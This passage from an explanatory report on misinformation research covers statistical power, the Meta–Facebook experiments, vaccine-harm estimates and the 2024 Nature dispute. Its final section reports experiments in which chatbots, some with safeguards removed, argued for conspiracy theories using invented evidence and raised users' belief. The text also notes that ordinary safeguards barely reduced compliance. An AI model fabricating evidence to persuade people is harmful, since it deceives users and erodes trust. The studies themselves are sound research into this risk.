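Adjusting for people's behaviour before the experiment improves these figures by removing variation unrelated to the treatment. If earlier behaviour explains half of the variation, the smallest detectable effect falls from 2.2 points to about 1.6, and detecting half a point takes about 78,500 people per group. Weighting a sample to resemble the population often reduces precision.

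An effect is harder to detect when exposure is concentrated among a few users. Suppose that untrustworthy sources raise vaccine refusal from 50% to 55% among the most exposed 23% of users and have no effect on anyone else. Removing all of this content would lower refusal in the whole sample by 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 points, which a study with 8,000 people per group would probably miss. Analysing heavy users separately would help, because a five-point effect is above the detection threshold of 4.6 points for that group. But if the treatment removed only 54% of the content they saw, and the effect shrank in proportion, refusal would fall by 2.7 points and the study would miss it more often than not. The null result among heavy users is therefore weaker evidence than the overall one, and Rizoiu notes that the estimates for them are less precise.

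It helps to ask which effects the data exclude instead of whether an effect is "significant". Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) did this in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which reports another experiment in the Meta collaboration. For 23,377 Facebook users, they reduced content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, which also reduced exposure to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims, and ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

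Nyhan and colleagues call these estimates precise, and they are by the standards of research on attitudes. But for a yes-or-no behaviour at 50%, 0.12 standard deviations is 6 percentage points, the same as the 60 extra refusals per 1,000 people caused by the vaccine claim in the first section's invented example. The Meta experiments are good evidence that cutting such content for a few months did not transform people's opinions, but they don't rule out effects large enough to matter to a health agency.

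### Leaving a platform altogether

Researchers can test a larger change in exposure by removing the whole platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, offered people $150 to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram account for the six weeks before the vote. The control group received $25 to leave for one week. Having both groups leave for a while reduced the risk that one would drop out more than the other, or guess what the researchers hoped to find.

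On a typical day during the main period, about 15% of the deactivation group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues therefore used random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect on compliers, the people whom the $150 persuaded to stay away. This instrument is far more credible than instruments based on football games or hills, because it was assigned by chance and the payment probably had little effect on politics except by keeping people off the platform.

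The study measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and some of it came from official records instead of people's own accounts.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect of leaving Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Surveys and state voting records | Close to zero; survey data exclude more than about 1.6 points either way |
| Campaign donations | Surveys and public records | Not significant |
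| Political participation | Survey | Down 0.167 standard deviations |
| Vote for Trump or Biden | Survey | Slightly fewer net votes for Trump; not significant by the study's standard |
| Knowledge of recent news | Survey | Down 0.098 standard deviations |
| Telling true claims from false ones | Survey | Up 0.042 standard deviations; not significant by the study's standard |
| Polarisation and perceived legitimacy of the election | Survey | Close to zero |

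*Results from Allcott and colleagues for 19,857 Facebook users.*

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Some of the drop was automatic, since people who had left Facebook could not post there.

The voting result shows why a null result can be hard to interpret. Allcott and colleagues scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to −0.005), which would happen if 1.3% of Trump voters switched to Biden. The interval excludes zero, but the researchers had tested eight main outcomes on two platforms, and 16 tests would produce 0.8 false alarms on average if nothing had any effect. They had set a stricter threshold in advance to allow for this, and the result just missed it. Missing the threshold means that the effect isn't established,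 but it isn't evidence that there was no effect.

The most relevant result is that people who left Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes, and that Joe Biden was a paedophile. Allcott and colleagues consider this consistent with Facebook increasing belief in misinformation, although the overall effect on telling true claims from false ones did not meet their threshold. Yet people who left were no more likely to agree that elections are free of fraud. Belief in a specific false claim about fraud seems to have weakened without changing the broader view of elections that one would expect to depend on it.

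None of this isolates the effect of false content, because people who left Facebook also lost accurate news, arguments with relatives and campaign advertising. The advertising alone may not have mattered much. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another experiment in the collaboration, removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks, and found no detectable effect on turnout, campaign contributions or political knowledge.

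The volunteers were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than two in every thousand ended up in the final sample. Those who did were more liberal and more interested in civic content than other users. Weighting can correct for those traits, but not for whatever makes a person willing to give up Facebook for $150. Someone who would refuse at any price may depend on Facebook much more for their view of the world.

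Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, tried a narrower intervention on WhatsApp, where rumours in Brazil travel mainly as images, videos and audio messages. Before the 2022 presidential election, they recruited more than 700 users and had a randomly chosen group switch off the automatic download of these files for three weeks. That group remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours then circulating, a drop of 0.38 standard deviations, and their recall of true headlines fell by less. On average, they were no better at judging which rumours were false, and no less polarised.

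With 350 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.21 standard deviations. This is five times the improvement in telling true from false that Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook, so the WhatsApp study could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

The average also combined opposite results. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received it became worse. Ventura and colleagues think this shows the need to study heavy users, which is sensible. But the second finding is odd, because people who rarely received political files had few to lose. They may have become worse because they lost the few accurate messages they used to get. Both results may also be partly due to chance, which is a common problem when researchers divide a small sample.

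Studies that follow people without intervening have found similar results for beliefs. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used two large panels with online tracking, one on the 2020 election and one on Covid-19. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

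But changing a feed can sometimes change opinions. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, cites a recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. He also argues that experiments on individual users don't capture how people learn to post what ranking rewards, which gradually changes what everyone can see.

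No experiment in the Meta collaboration measured the effect of cleaning everyone's feed, which could be larger than the effect of cleaning a few people's. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues changed the feeds of about 8,000 people out of 231 million. A change that small gives nobody a reason to stop producing false stories, and the participants' friends go on reading and repeating them. Researchers could get closer to the effect of cleaning everyone's feed by randomising whole towns or groups of friends, but they would then have far fewer independent units to compare, and so much less statistical power.

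### Adding a falsehood

Removal experiments study people who have already seen a great deal of false content. Researchers can instead show some people a claim that most have not seen. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, did this with about 8,000 people in the UK and the United States in September 2020, before either country had approved a vaccine. Some saw false or misleading posts about Covid-19 vaccines and others saw accurate ones. Among people who had said they would definitely get vaccinated, the false posts lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the United States, relative to the accurate posts.

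This effect is much larger than one would expect from the removal experiments. Timing may be part of the reason, since few people could have had settled views about a vaccine that did not exist yet. De Saint Laurent and colleagues showed unvaccinated adults an invented headline later, in the summer of 2021, and detected no effect on their intentions. The comparison group may also matter, because Loomba and colleagues' control group read accurate information about vaccines, and any reassurance it provided would add to the measured gap.

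Greene and Murphy (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of fake news on behavior*, found smaller and less consistent effects. They showed invented news stories about Covid-19 to 3,746 people. A story about problems with a forthcoming contact-tracing app reduced people's willingness to download it by 5%, but other stories had no measurable effect on the related intentions. Although the title refers to behavior, the study measured what people said they would do.

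Experiments with a single exposure can overestimate or underestimate the effect of false content. Participants have to look at a post they might have scrolled past at home, and they answer questions before anyone has had a chance to contradict it, which exaggerates the effect. But one post from a stranger may be much less persuasive than the same claim repeated every week by a friend. Researchers also have good ethical reasons to tell participants the truth afterwards, so it is difficult to learn what the falsehood would have done over the following months.

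People don't always act on their intentions, which adds to the uncertainty. In Loomba and colleagues' study, someone who went from "definitely" intending to get vaccinated to only leaning towards it counts as part of the decline, but may well have been vaccinated anyway. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' video promoting vaccination made people online keener on the vaccine but didn't bring more patients to the clinic.

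Attempts to make people more resistant to falsehoods have also looked weaker outside surveys. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes a field study on Twitter in which some users saw an "inoculation" video, meant to prepare them for manipulative content. Afterwards, links to unreliable sites made up 0.47% of the posts with links in both groups, with more than eight million of these posts in each group. An earlier study had found that such a video helped people on a rating task, but this one did not reproduce that result either. The video may therefore not have improved people's judgement at all, rather than improving it without changing what they shared.

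The best available evidence on how changes in vaccination intentions affect uptake comes from the study in which accurate messages raised intentions by 2.7 points and uptake by 1.3. If falsehoods worked in the same proportion, the 6-point drop in intentions that Loomba and colleagues found would reduce uptake by about 3 points. But the 1.3-point increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true effect of falsehoods on uptake could also be close to zero. Distinguishing a 3-point drop from no effect would require about 4,400 people per group, along with their vaccination records.

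## From average effects to total harm

Even very large experiments cannot detect an effect of a small fraction of a percentage point, but such an effect can matter when millions of people see the same claim. To judge how much harm false content does, researchers have to combine its average effect with the number of people who see it and the harm that results when someone acts differently.

### Counting changed decisions

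The basic accounting is:

total harm = people exposed × average effect × cost per changed act + spillovers

In an invented example, 50 million people see a false claim about a vaccine, and the claim raises the share who refuse it by 0.05 percentage points. That adds up to 50,000,000 × 0.0005 = 25,000 extra refusals. If about half would refuse anyway, an experiment would need roughly 15.7 million people per group to detect the effect reliably.

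Suppose another claim circulates among 20,000 people and raises refusal by 10 percentage points. An experiment with about 400 people per group would usually detect this effect, but the claim causes only 2,000 extra refusals.

The ranking can reverse when the acts differ in how much harm they do. If the 25,000 people skip a booster that would have helped them very little, and the 2,000 refuse a measles vaccine during an outbreak, the second claim may do more harm.

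This arithmetic shows that harm could be large even when experiments detect no effect, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists. An experiment too small to detect a rise of 0.05 points is also too small to detect a fall of the same size, which would mean 25,000 fewer refusals.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made the best-known attempt at such a calculation in a 2024 article in *Science*. They reasoned that content affects many people's behaviour only if it is both persuasive and widely seen, so they estimated the two separately. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the steps:

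1. In randomised survey experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on people's intentions to get a Covid-19 vaccine.
2. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The one quality that reliably predicted an effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
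3. The researchers used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that many people saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
4. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

False claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points in the experiments, according to CIDRAP. Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million American users. A rough version of the calculation for flagged links is therefore:

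8.7 million ÷ 233 million × 1.5 points = 0.056 points per user

Allen and colleagues' own estimate for flagged links was 0.05 points per user. For unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, they estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

Flagged links did more damage per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

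In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

| | Flagged links | Unflagged sceptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in vaccination intentions per user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |
| Lost intentions among 233 million users | about 117,000 | about 5.3 million |
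| Lost vaccinations, if 56% of lost intentions count | about 65,000 | about 3 million |

*The first row gives Allen and colleagues' estimates. The other figures are calculated from them, using the 56% implied by their estimate of 3 million.*

Flagged falsehoods had a small effect only by comparison. If the estimates are right, they still cost tens of thousands of vaccinations.

### What the factor of 46 compares

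The comparison is between flagged and unflagged content, not between false and true content. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers describing the second group as "unflagged content that nonetheless encouraged vaccine skepticism". That covers accurate reports, misleading headlines and false claims that no fact-checker had reviewed. Low-credibility websites received 5.1% of the views, 17 times as many as flagged links, so false content may account for part of the 2.28 points.

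Researchers disagree about whether the *Tribune* headline was misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as misinformation because it implied, without evidence, that the vaccine had killed the doctor. The same report describes the headline as technically not false, so a definition limited to false claims would exclude it.

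Flagged links may also have had few views partly because Facebook reduced the circulation of posts that fact-checkers rated false. The 0.3% was measured after this moderation. Without fact-checking, flagged falsehoods could have reached many more people, and the factor might have been well below 46.

Even so, the factor of 46 is more reliable than either of the totals used to calculate it. If every headline is half as persuasive in a real feed as in a survey, both totals fall by half and the ratio stays the same. The ratio changes only if an error affects the two kinds of link differently.

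Repetition could cause such an error. Users saw an average of nearly 12 vaccine-related links over the three months, and some saw far more. Adding up the effects assumes that the tenth worrying headline is as persuasive as the first, but van der Linden and colleagues report that repeating a claim raises belief most during the first few exposures. If headlines work similarly, the calculation exaggerates the effect of sceptical stories that people saw repeatedly. The exaggeration is probably smaller for flagged links, because most users never saw one.

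### From intentions to vaccinations

The estimate of 3 million lost vaccinations depends on how often a weaker intention leads to a missed vaccination. In several studies, researchers asked people about their plans and later checked what they had done. In *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of those who had planned to get vaccinated did so, compared with 56% of the undecided and 22% of the unwilling.

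If a headline moved someone from willing to undecided, and that person then behaved like others who were undecided, their chance of vaccination would fall by about 40 percentage points. A move from willing to unwilling would lower it by about 75 points. The 56% implied by Allen and colleagues' estimate falls between these two figures.

But this reasoning reintroduces selection bias. People who had been undecided for months probably had lasting reasons for doubt, while someone who answers a survey more cautiously after reading one headline may forget it within a week. Many Americans were also not yet eligible for a vaccine in early 2021, so they had time to change their minds again.

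People's plans shifted towards vaccination during 2021. *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior* (Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk, 2022) followed 918 Polish people from February to August and found that many who had been undecided or opposed got vaccinated. In Britain, *Psychosocial factors affecting COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the UK* (Smith, Sim and colleagues, 2023) found that more people had been vaccinated than had said they intended to be. Doubts evidently often faded or were outweighed by other pressures, which suggests that a headline affected behaviour less than the 40-point gap implies.

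A headline can also reduce intentions to get vaccinated by more than it reduces vaccination, because it does no further harm when it puts off someone who would have missed the appointment anyway. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites research on seasonal flu in which only about half of those who intended to get vaccinated did so, while almost none of those who did not intend to get vaccinated did.

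Experimental evidence on how changes in intentions affect vaccination is limited. In the trial of accurate pro-vaccine messages, the estimated rise in uptake was about half the rise in intentions, but uptake may not have risen at all. Depending on the ratio of uptake to intentions, 5.3 million lost intentions could mean anywhere from almost no lost vaccinations to nearly 4 million. Allen and colleagues' estimate of 3 million is plausible, but nobody has measured the actual number.

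### An estimate from county vaccination records

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden avoided survey intentions altogether in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*. They fitted an epidemic model to vaccinations and cases in American counties between February and August 2021. For each county, the model describes how the share of susceptible people who are unwilling to be vaccinated, α, changes over time:

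change in α = (γ_p + γ_e × E) × (1 − α)

E is exposure to anti-vaccine tweets per person. The researchers estimated it from how often people in each county retweeted users in other counties, and how many anti-vaccine tweets users in those other counties posted. γ_e measures how strongly exposure makes people unwilling to get vaccinated, and γ_p covers every other reason they become unwilling.

By one estimate, anti-vaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination, with a 95% credible interval of 572,000 to 926,000. In the same model, 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated over the period, so the tweets explain less than 3% of the increase.

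To estimate the harm from each refusal, the researchers used the average rates for unvaccinated people, 3,870 cases and 57 deaths per 100,000. This gives 29,000 cases and 430 deaths among the 750,000. Vaccination would have prevented about 93% of these cases and 94% of these deaths, or roughly 27,000 cases and 400 deaths. The published totals appear to omit this adjustment. They also exclude infections passed on to others and anything after August 2021. With the same adjustment, 3 million missed vaccinations would have led to about 1,600 deaths over those six months.

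Bollenbacher and colleagues call the relationship causal, but their model does not rule out confounding. It gives each county its own starting level of unwillingness to be vaccinated and assumes that unwillingness from other causes grows at the same underlying rate everywhere. If Republican counties were turning against the vaccine faster for political reasons, and also retweeted more anti-vaccine posts, the model's estimate of the tweets' effect would include the effect of politics.

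The relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled exposure between counties. As with the placebo analyses of the Rimini ruling, this makes a coincidence unlikely but does not rule out another cause, such as county politics. The credible interval does not account for this uncertainty. The estimate also does not isolate the effect of false content, because the software detected anti-vaccine sentiment and did not check whether a tweet was true.

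### When a few people account for the effect

The accounting formula uses an average, and very different situations can produce the same average. In the first example, the 25,000 refusals could have come from all 50 million people becoming very slightly more likely to refuse, or from a 5-point rise in refusal among 500,000 people and no effect on anyone else.

They require very different studies, however. An experiment that recruits only from the 500,000 susceptible people needs fewer than 1,600 per group, compared with 15.7 million for the whole audience. Researchers can therefore use much smaller samples if they recruit heavy users, provided that heavy users are the susceptible ones and are willing to take part. They also have to choose the group in advance so that chance patterns do not mislead them.

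Each refusal can also do more harm when refusals are concentrated. Measles spreads more easily among 25,000 unvaccinated children in a few towns than among the same number scattered across a country.

### Rare acts of violence

Violence is so rare that almost no average will show a change in it. Suppose that false content doubles the number of people who commit an attack each year from one to two per million. In an audience of 10 million, that would mean ten more attackers a year, but an experiment would need more than 20 million people per group to detect the difference. Surveys of attitudes would not help, because ten people would not visibly change an average across millions.

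Records that cover a whole population are more useful, such as the incident data Jiménez Durán and colleagues used to study Germany's moderation law. But such studies rarely separate false claims from insults or incitement.

Investigators can also start with an attack and look for its causes. In 2016, a man fired a rifle inside a Washington pizzeria. He had gone there to investigate "Pizzagate", a false story about a child-abuse ring at the restaurant. The story almost certainly explains why he chose that restaurant, since he had no other known reason to go there armed. But we can't tell from one case how often false stories lead to violence, or whether he would otherwise have attacked something else.

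### Infections and other spillovers

When someone refuses a vaccine, other people may catch the disease as a result. The damage can grow much faster than the number of refusals. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 15 others. The average number infected, R, is therefore about 15 times the share of people who are not immune. While R is below 1, each imported case leads on average to this many cases, including the first:

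1 ÷ (1 − R)

If 94.7% of people are immune, R is about 0.8 and each imported case leads to five cases in total. If immunity falls to 94%, R rises to 0.9 and the total doubles to ten. At about 93.3%, R reaches 1 and outbreaks can keep growing. A fall in vaccination that is barely detectable in a survey can double the number of children who get measles.

*What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* describes an extreme case in Samoa. Two children died in 2018 after nurses mixed the MMR vaccine with the wrong liquid, and local campaigners used Facebook to discourage vaccination. Coverage fell to 31%, and a measles outbreak in 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths among about 200,000 people.

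We cannot attribute all 83 deaths to false content, because parents had also heard about two real deaths and the government suspended MMR vaccination for months. The case shows how much damage low vaccination coverage can do, but not how much the Facebook campaign contributed to it.

Researchers can measure spillovers directly by randomly assigning whole towns to have either a large or a small share of their residents treated. If untreated residents behave differently in the heavily treated towns, the effect has spread. To work out the effect on infections, researchers usually have to combine an estimated change in vaccination with an epidemic model, as Bursztyn and colleagues did for television viewers.

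Spillovers through politicians and journalists are harder to measure. A minister might weaken a vaccination policy because a false story has alarmed a few thousand vocal constituents, affecting millions who never saw the story. Tay and colleagues describe false narratives as building up from many sources and then spreading to people who never encountered the original claims. A country has only one national government, so researchers can rarely run a randomised experiment. They can trace who repeated a claim and when, or compare similar regions whose leaders reacted differently, but a politician who repeats a claim may have believed it already.

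Simulation is another option. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) modelled political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, giving every user a chronological feed made the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more. An experiment on individual users would miss such a change. But the model holds the posts of politicians and news outlets fixed, so it cannot capture how they would react, and it predicts retweets rather than beliefs or harm.

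### The dispute in *Nature*

In June 2024, *Nature* published two opposing articles in the same issue. Budak and colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates how much false content people see on social media and how much it affects them. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Ecker and colleagues later defended their position in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. Ecker was also a co-author of Tay and colleagues' paper.

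Budak and colleagues' argument has four main premises:

1. False and inflammatory content is a tiny part of what most people see.
2. A small minority sees most of it, and many of them already hold extreme views and look for it.
3. Evidence that it causes broad social problems is mostly correlational, and the better-designed studies often find little or no effect.
4. People who claim that it causes such problems should provide evidence.

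They conclude that the usual claims about mass persuasion are unsupported and that researchers and platforms should focus on the most exposed users, and on politicians and news media that spread falsehoods to large audiences.

#### How much people see

On the first premise, Budak and colleagues show how large numbers can mislead. Russian posts reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

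Ecker and colleagues reply that the amount is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions". Tay and colleagues point out that studies often count only websites known for fabricated stories, and so miss slanted or misleading material from other sources. Budak and colleagues agree that counting whole sources can miss falsehoods but note that it can also exaggerate exposure.

Researchers also disagree about whether the share of a person's reading matters. Budak and colleagues think a tiny share probably has a small effect, partly because other messages compete with it. Allen and colleagues' method counts views without considering share. Budak and colleagues report that 776 million views made up 0.04% of American Facebook views in early 2023. If total viewing was similar in early 2021, the *Tribune* story accounted for about 0.003% of views, slightly less than the Russian posts' share.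 Yet Allen and colleagues rank the story among the most damaging links in their data.

Either a tiny share can do substantial harm, or the survey experiments overstate what a headline does in a crowded feed. Watts co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between two camps. An experiment could test the second possibility by showing people the same headline among ten other posts or among a thousand, then measuring their intentions a week later.

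#### Who sees it

On the second premise, the two sides mostly agree about the facts. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. The sceptics Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, quoted in PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, go further and call misinformation "largely a symptom of deeper problems" such as distrust.

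Tay and colleagues answer that content can do harm even if it only strengthens existing views, and that someone may target vulnerable people with it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that concentrated exposure is harmless, but it doesn't apply to Budak and colleagues, who think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the most exposed users.

#### What it causes

The third premise involves the clearest factual disagreement. Ecker and colleagues say that existing research demonstrates causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Tay and colleagues cite the study that used Fox News's channel position as an instrument, but its estimates include the effects of years of partisan viewing. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment in which people who saw climate misinformation were less likely to sign a petition, which is a real act but takes little effort.

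Van der Linden, a co-author of *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, also led the 2025 consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. Van der Linden and colleagues found that effects are typically very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes and small on average on intentions. They also found that few studies measure real behaviour directly. They cite a meta-analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in conspiracy theories, so some of the influence runs from behaviour to belief.

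Budak and colleagues say that social media platforms are almost certainly responsible for some problems. So neither side thinks the effect is zero, but they have no agreed estimate of its size. Both warn that most of the evidence comes from Western countries. Budak and colleagues think harm may be greater elsewhere, and report that Facebook spent only 13% of its moderation hours on content outside the United States in 2020.

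#### What counts as misinformation

In *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, published in Scientific American, Allen and Rand think the dispute "largely hinges on definitions". They argue that fabricated stories from disreputable sites are rare, but that misinformation is common and influential if the term includes misleading headlines and politicians' false statements. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) make a similar criticism of Budak and colleagues.

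This explains much of the disagreement, but a broad definition of misinformation can also guarantee the conclusion. Allen and Rand consider defining misinformation as anything that leads people to be misinformed, and treat widespread misconceptions as a sign that it is common and influential. But people can hold a false belief without having seen false content, so the number who hold one is a poor measure of the content's effect.

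The number of people exposed and the average effect also have to refer to the same content. Multiplying the 1.5-point effect of a false claim by the audience for all sceptical stories gives a very large number, but it doesn't measure the total effect of either the claim or the stories.

Budak and colleagues would probably accept much of the broader case, since they also blame politicians and mainstream media for spreading falsehoods. But a president's false statement on television is not evidence of what social media posts do.

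#### Who has to prove what

Budak and colleagues argue that people who make causal claims should have to prove them, and worry that unsupported claims divert attention from worse problems. They add that if the mere presence of false content reduces public trust, exaggerating its scale makes matters worse. Ecker and colleagues worry more that policymakers will take "unproven" to mean "safe to ignore". Tay and colleagues note that researchers often cannot expose people to dangerous falsehoods or get platforms' data, so evidence may be missing partly because researchers were not allowed to collect it.

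How much proof is reasonable depends on what someone proposes to do. Suppose that a false claim either causes 25,000 refusals or has no effect, and that warning labels would prevent a tenth of any refusals it causes. The labels also make some people doubt accurate advice, which leads to 500 refusals. If p is the probability that the claim is harmful, the labels are worthwhile when:

p × 2,500 > 500

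They are therefore worth using if the probability is above 20%. If they caused 2,000 refusals instead, it would have to be above 80%.

Such side effects are a concern. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports both effects for common measures such as fact-checking and media literacy training. Laws can do much more harm. Pasquetto and colleagues cite a count of more than 120 journalists arrested or imprisoned under misinformation laws since 2016. The evidence on vaccine headlines is probably strong enough to justify asking editors to write them more carefully, which has few downsides, but it is far too weak to justify prosecuting their writers.

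## Experiments on whether AI-generated falsehoods persuade

Until a few years ago, people produced nearly all false content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write it cheaply and argue for it in conversations with individual readers. Researchers have mostly used randomised experiments to test how well this persuades people.

### Posts, fake videos and conversations

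AI-generated falsehoods take at least three forms, and results for one need not hold for another.

Among AI-generated falsehoods, written posts and still images are the most similar to older false content. Readers can't question them and will often scroll past. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted views on policies such as a carbon tax. But a person could have written similar messages, so AI may change the cost of producing such content more than its effect.

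A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio or video that seems to show someone saying or doing something they never did. It works as apparent evidence rather than an argument, so its effect probably depends on whether viewers think it is real and what they already know about the person.

A chatbot can ask why someone doubts a claim and then answer that doubt. Unlike reading a headline, this requires the person to keep talking to it.

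*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages written by the same models. Conversations changed political opinions 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The first study was very large and is probably the better guide, but it doesn't establish that conversations persuade more because the model answers objections. They could also persuade more because people read far more than 200 words in them. Giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point of opinion change on a 100-point scale.

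### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct test of whether AI-generated falsehoods persuade people is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

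One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Most participants' confidence changed much less than this participant's did.

| Experiment | Model | People | Chatbot argued for the theory | Chatbot argued against it |
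|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, retrained to remove its safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |

*Average change in confidence, in points out of 100. Results from Costello and colleagues. The fourth model in experiment 4 was GPT-5.2.*

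In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, but very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Random assignment establishes only the gap between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment. Splitting that gap into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 requires assuming that confidence would have stayed the same without the conversation. There was no control group to check this, but Costello and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

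GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. With them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. But telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often arguing against it instead. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as before. Much of what it said in these conversations was true but misleading, so a fact-checker looking at one claim at a time would have found little to correct.

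The second and third experiments recruited people separately, so the comparison between them is not randomised, and the average age was 59 in one and 48 in the other. But the case against conspiracies worked about equally well in both, so the third group was probably not just harder to persuade.

The fourth experiment randomly assigned people to models. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and people came away 14 points less confident in the theory. The other three models mostly complied. About 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's pro-conspiracy claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet Claude had the largest estimated effect. These results apply to particular models with particular safeguards, and a new version can change them in either direction.

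Correction worked very well. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have deceived them, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving them slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start.

Few real corrections will be this good, because the second chatbot had the full transcript of the first conversation and began correcting the falsehoods within minutes. Someone misled outside the experiment might hear a correction weeks later, or never. Because the correction came so soon, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

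### What people would post

Before and after the conversation in the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2.

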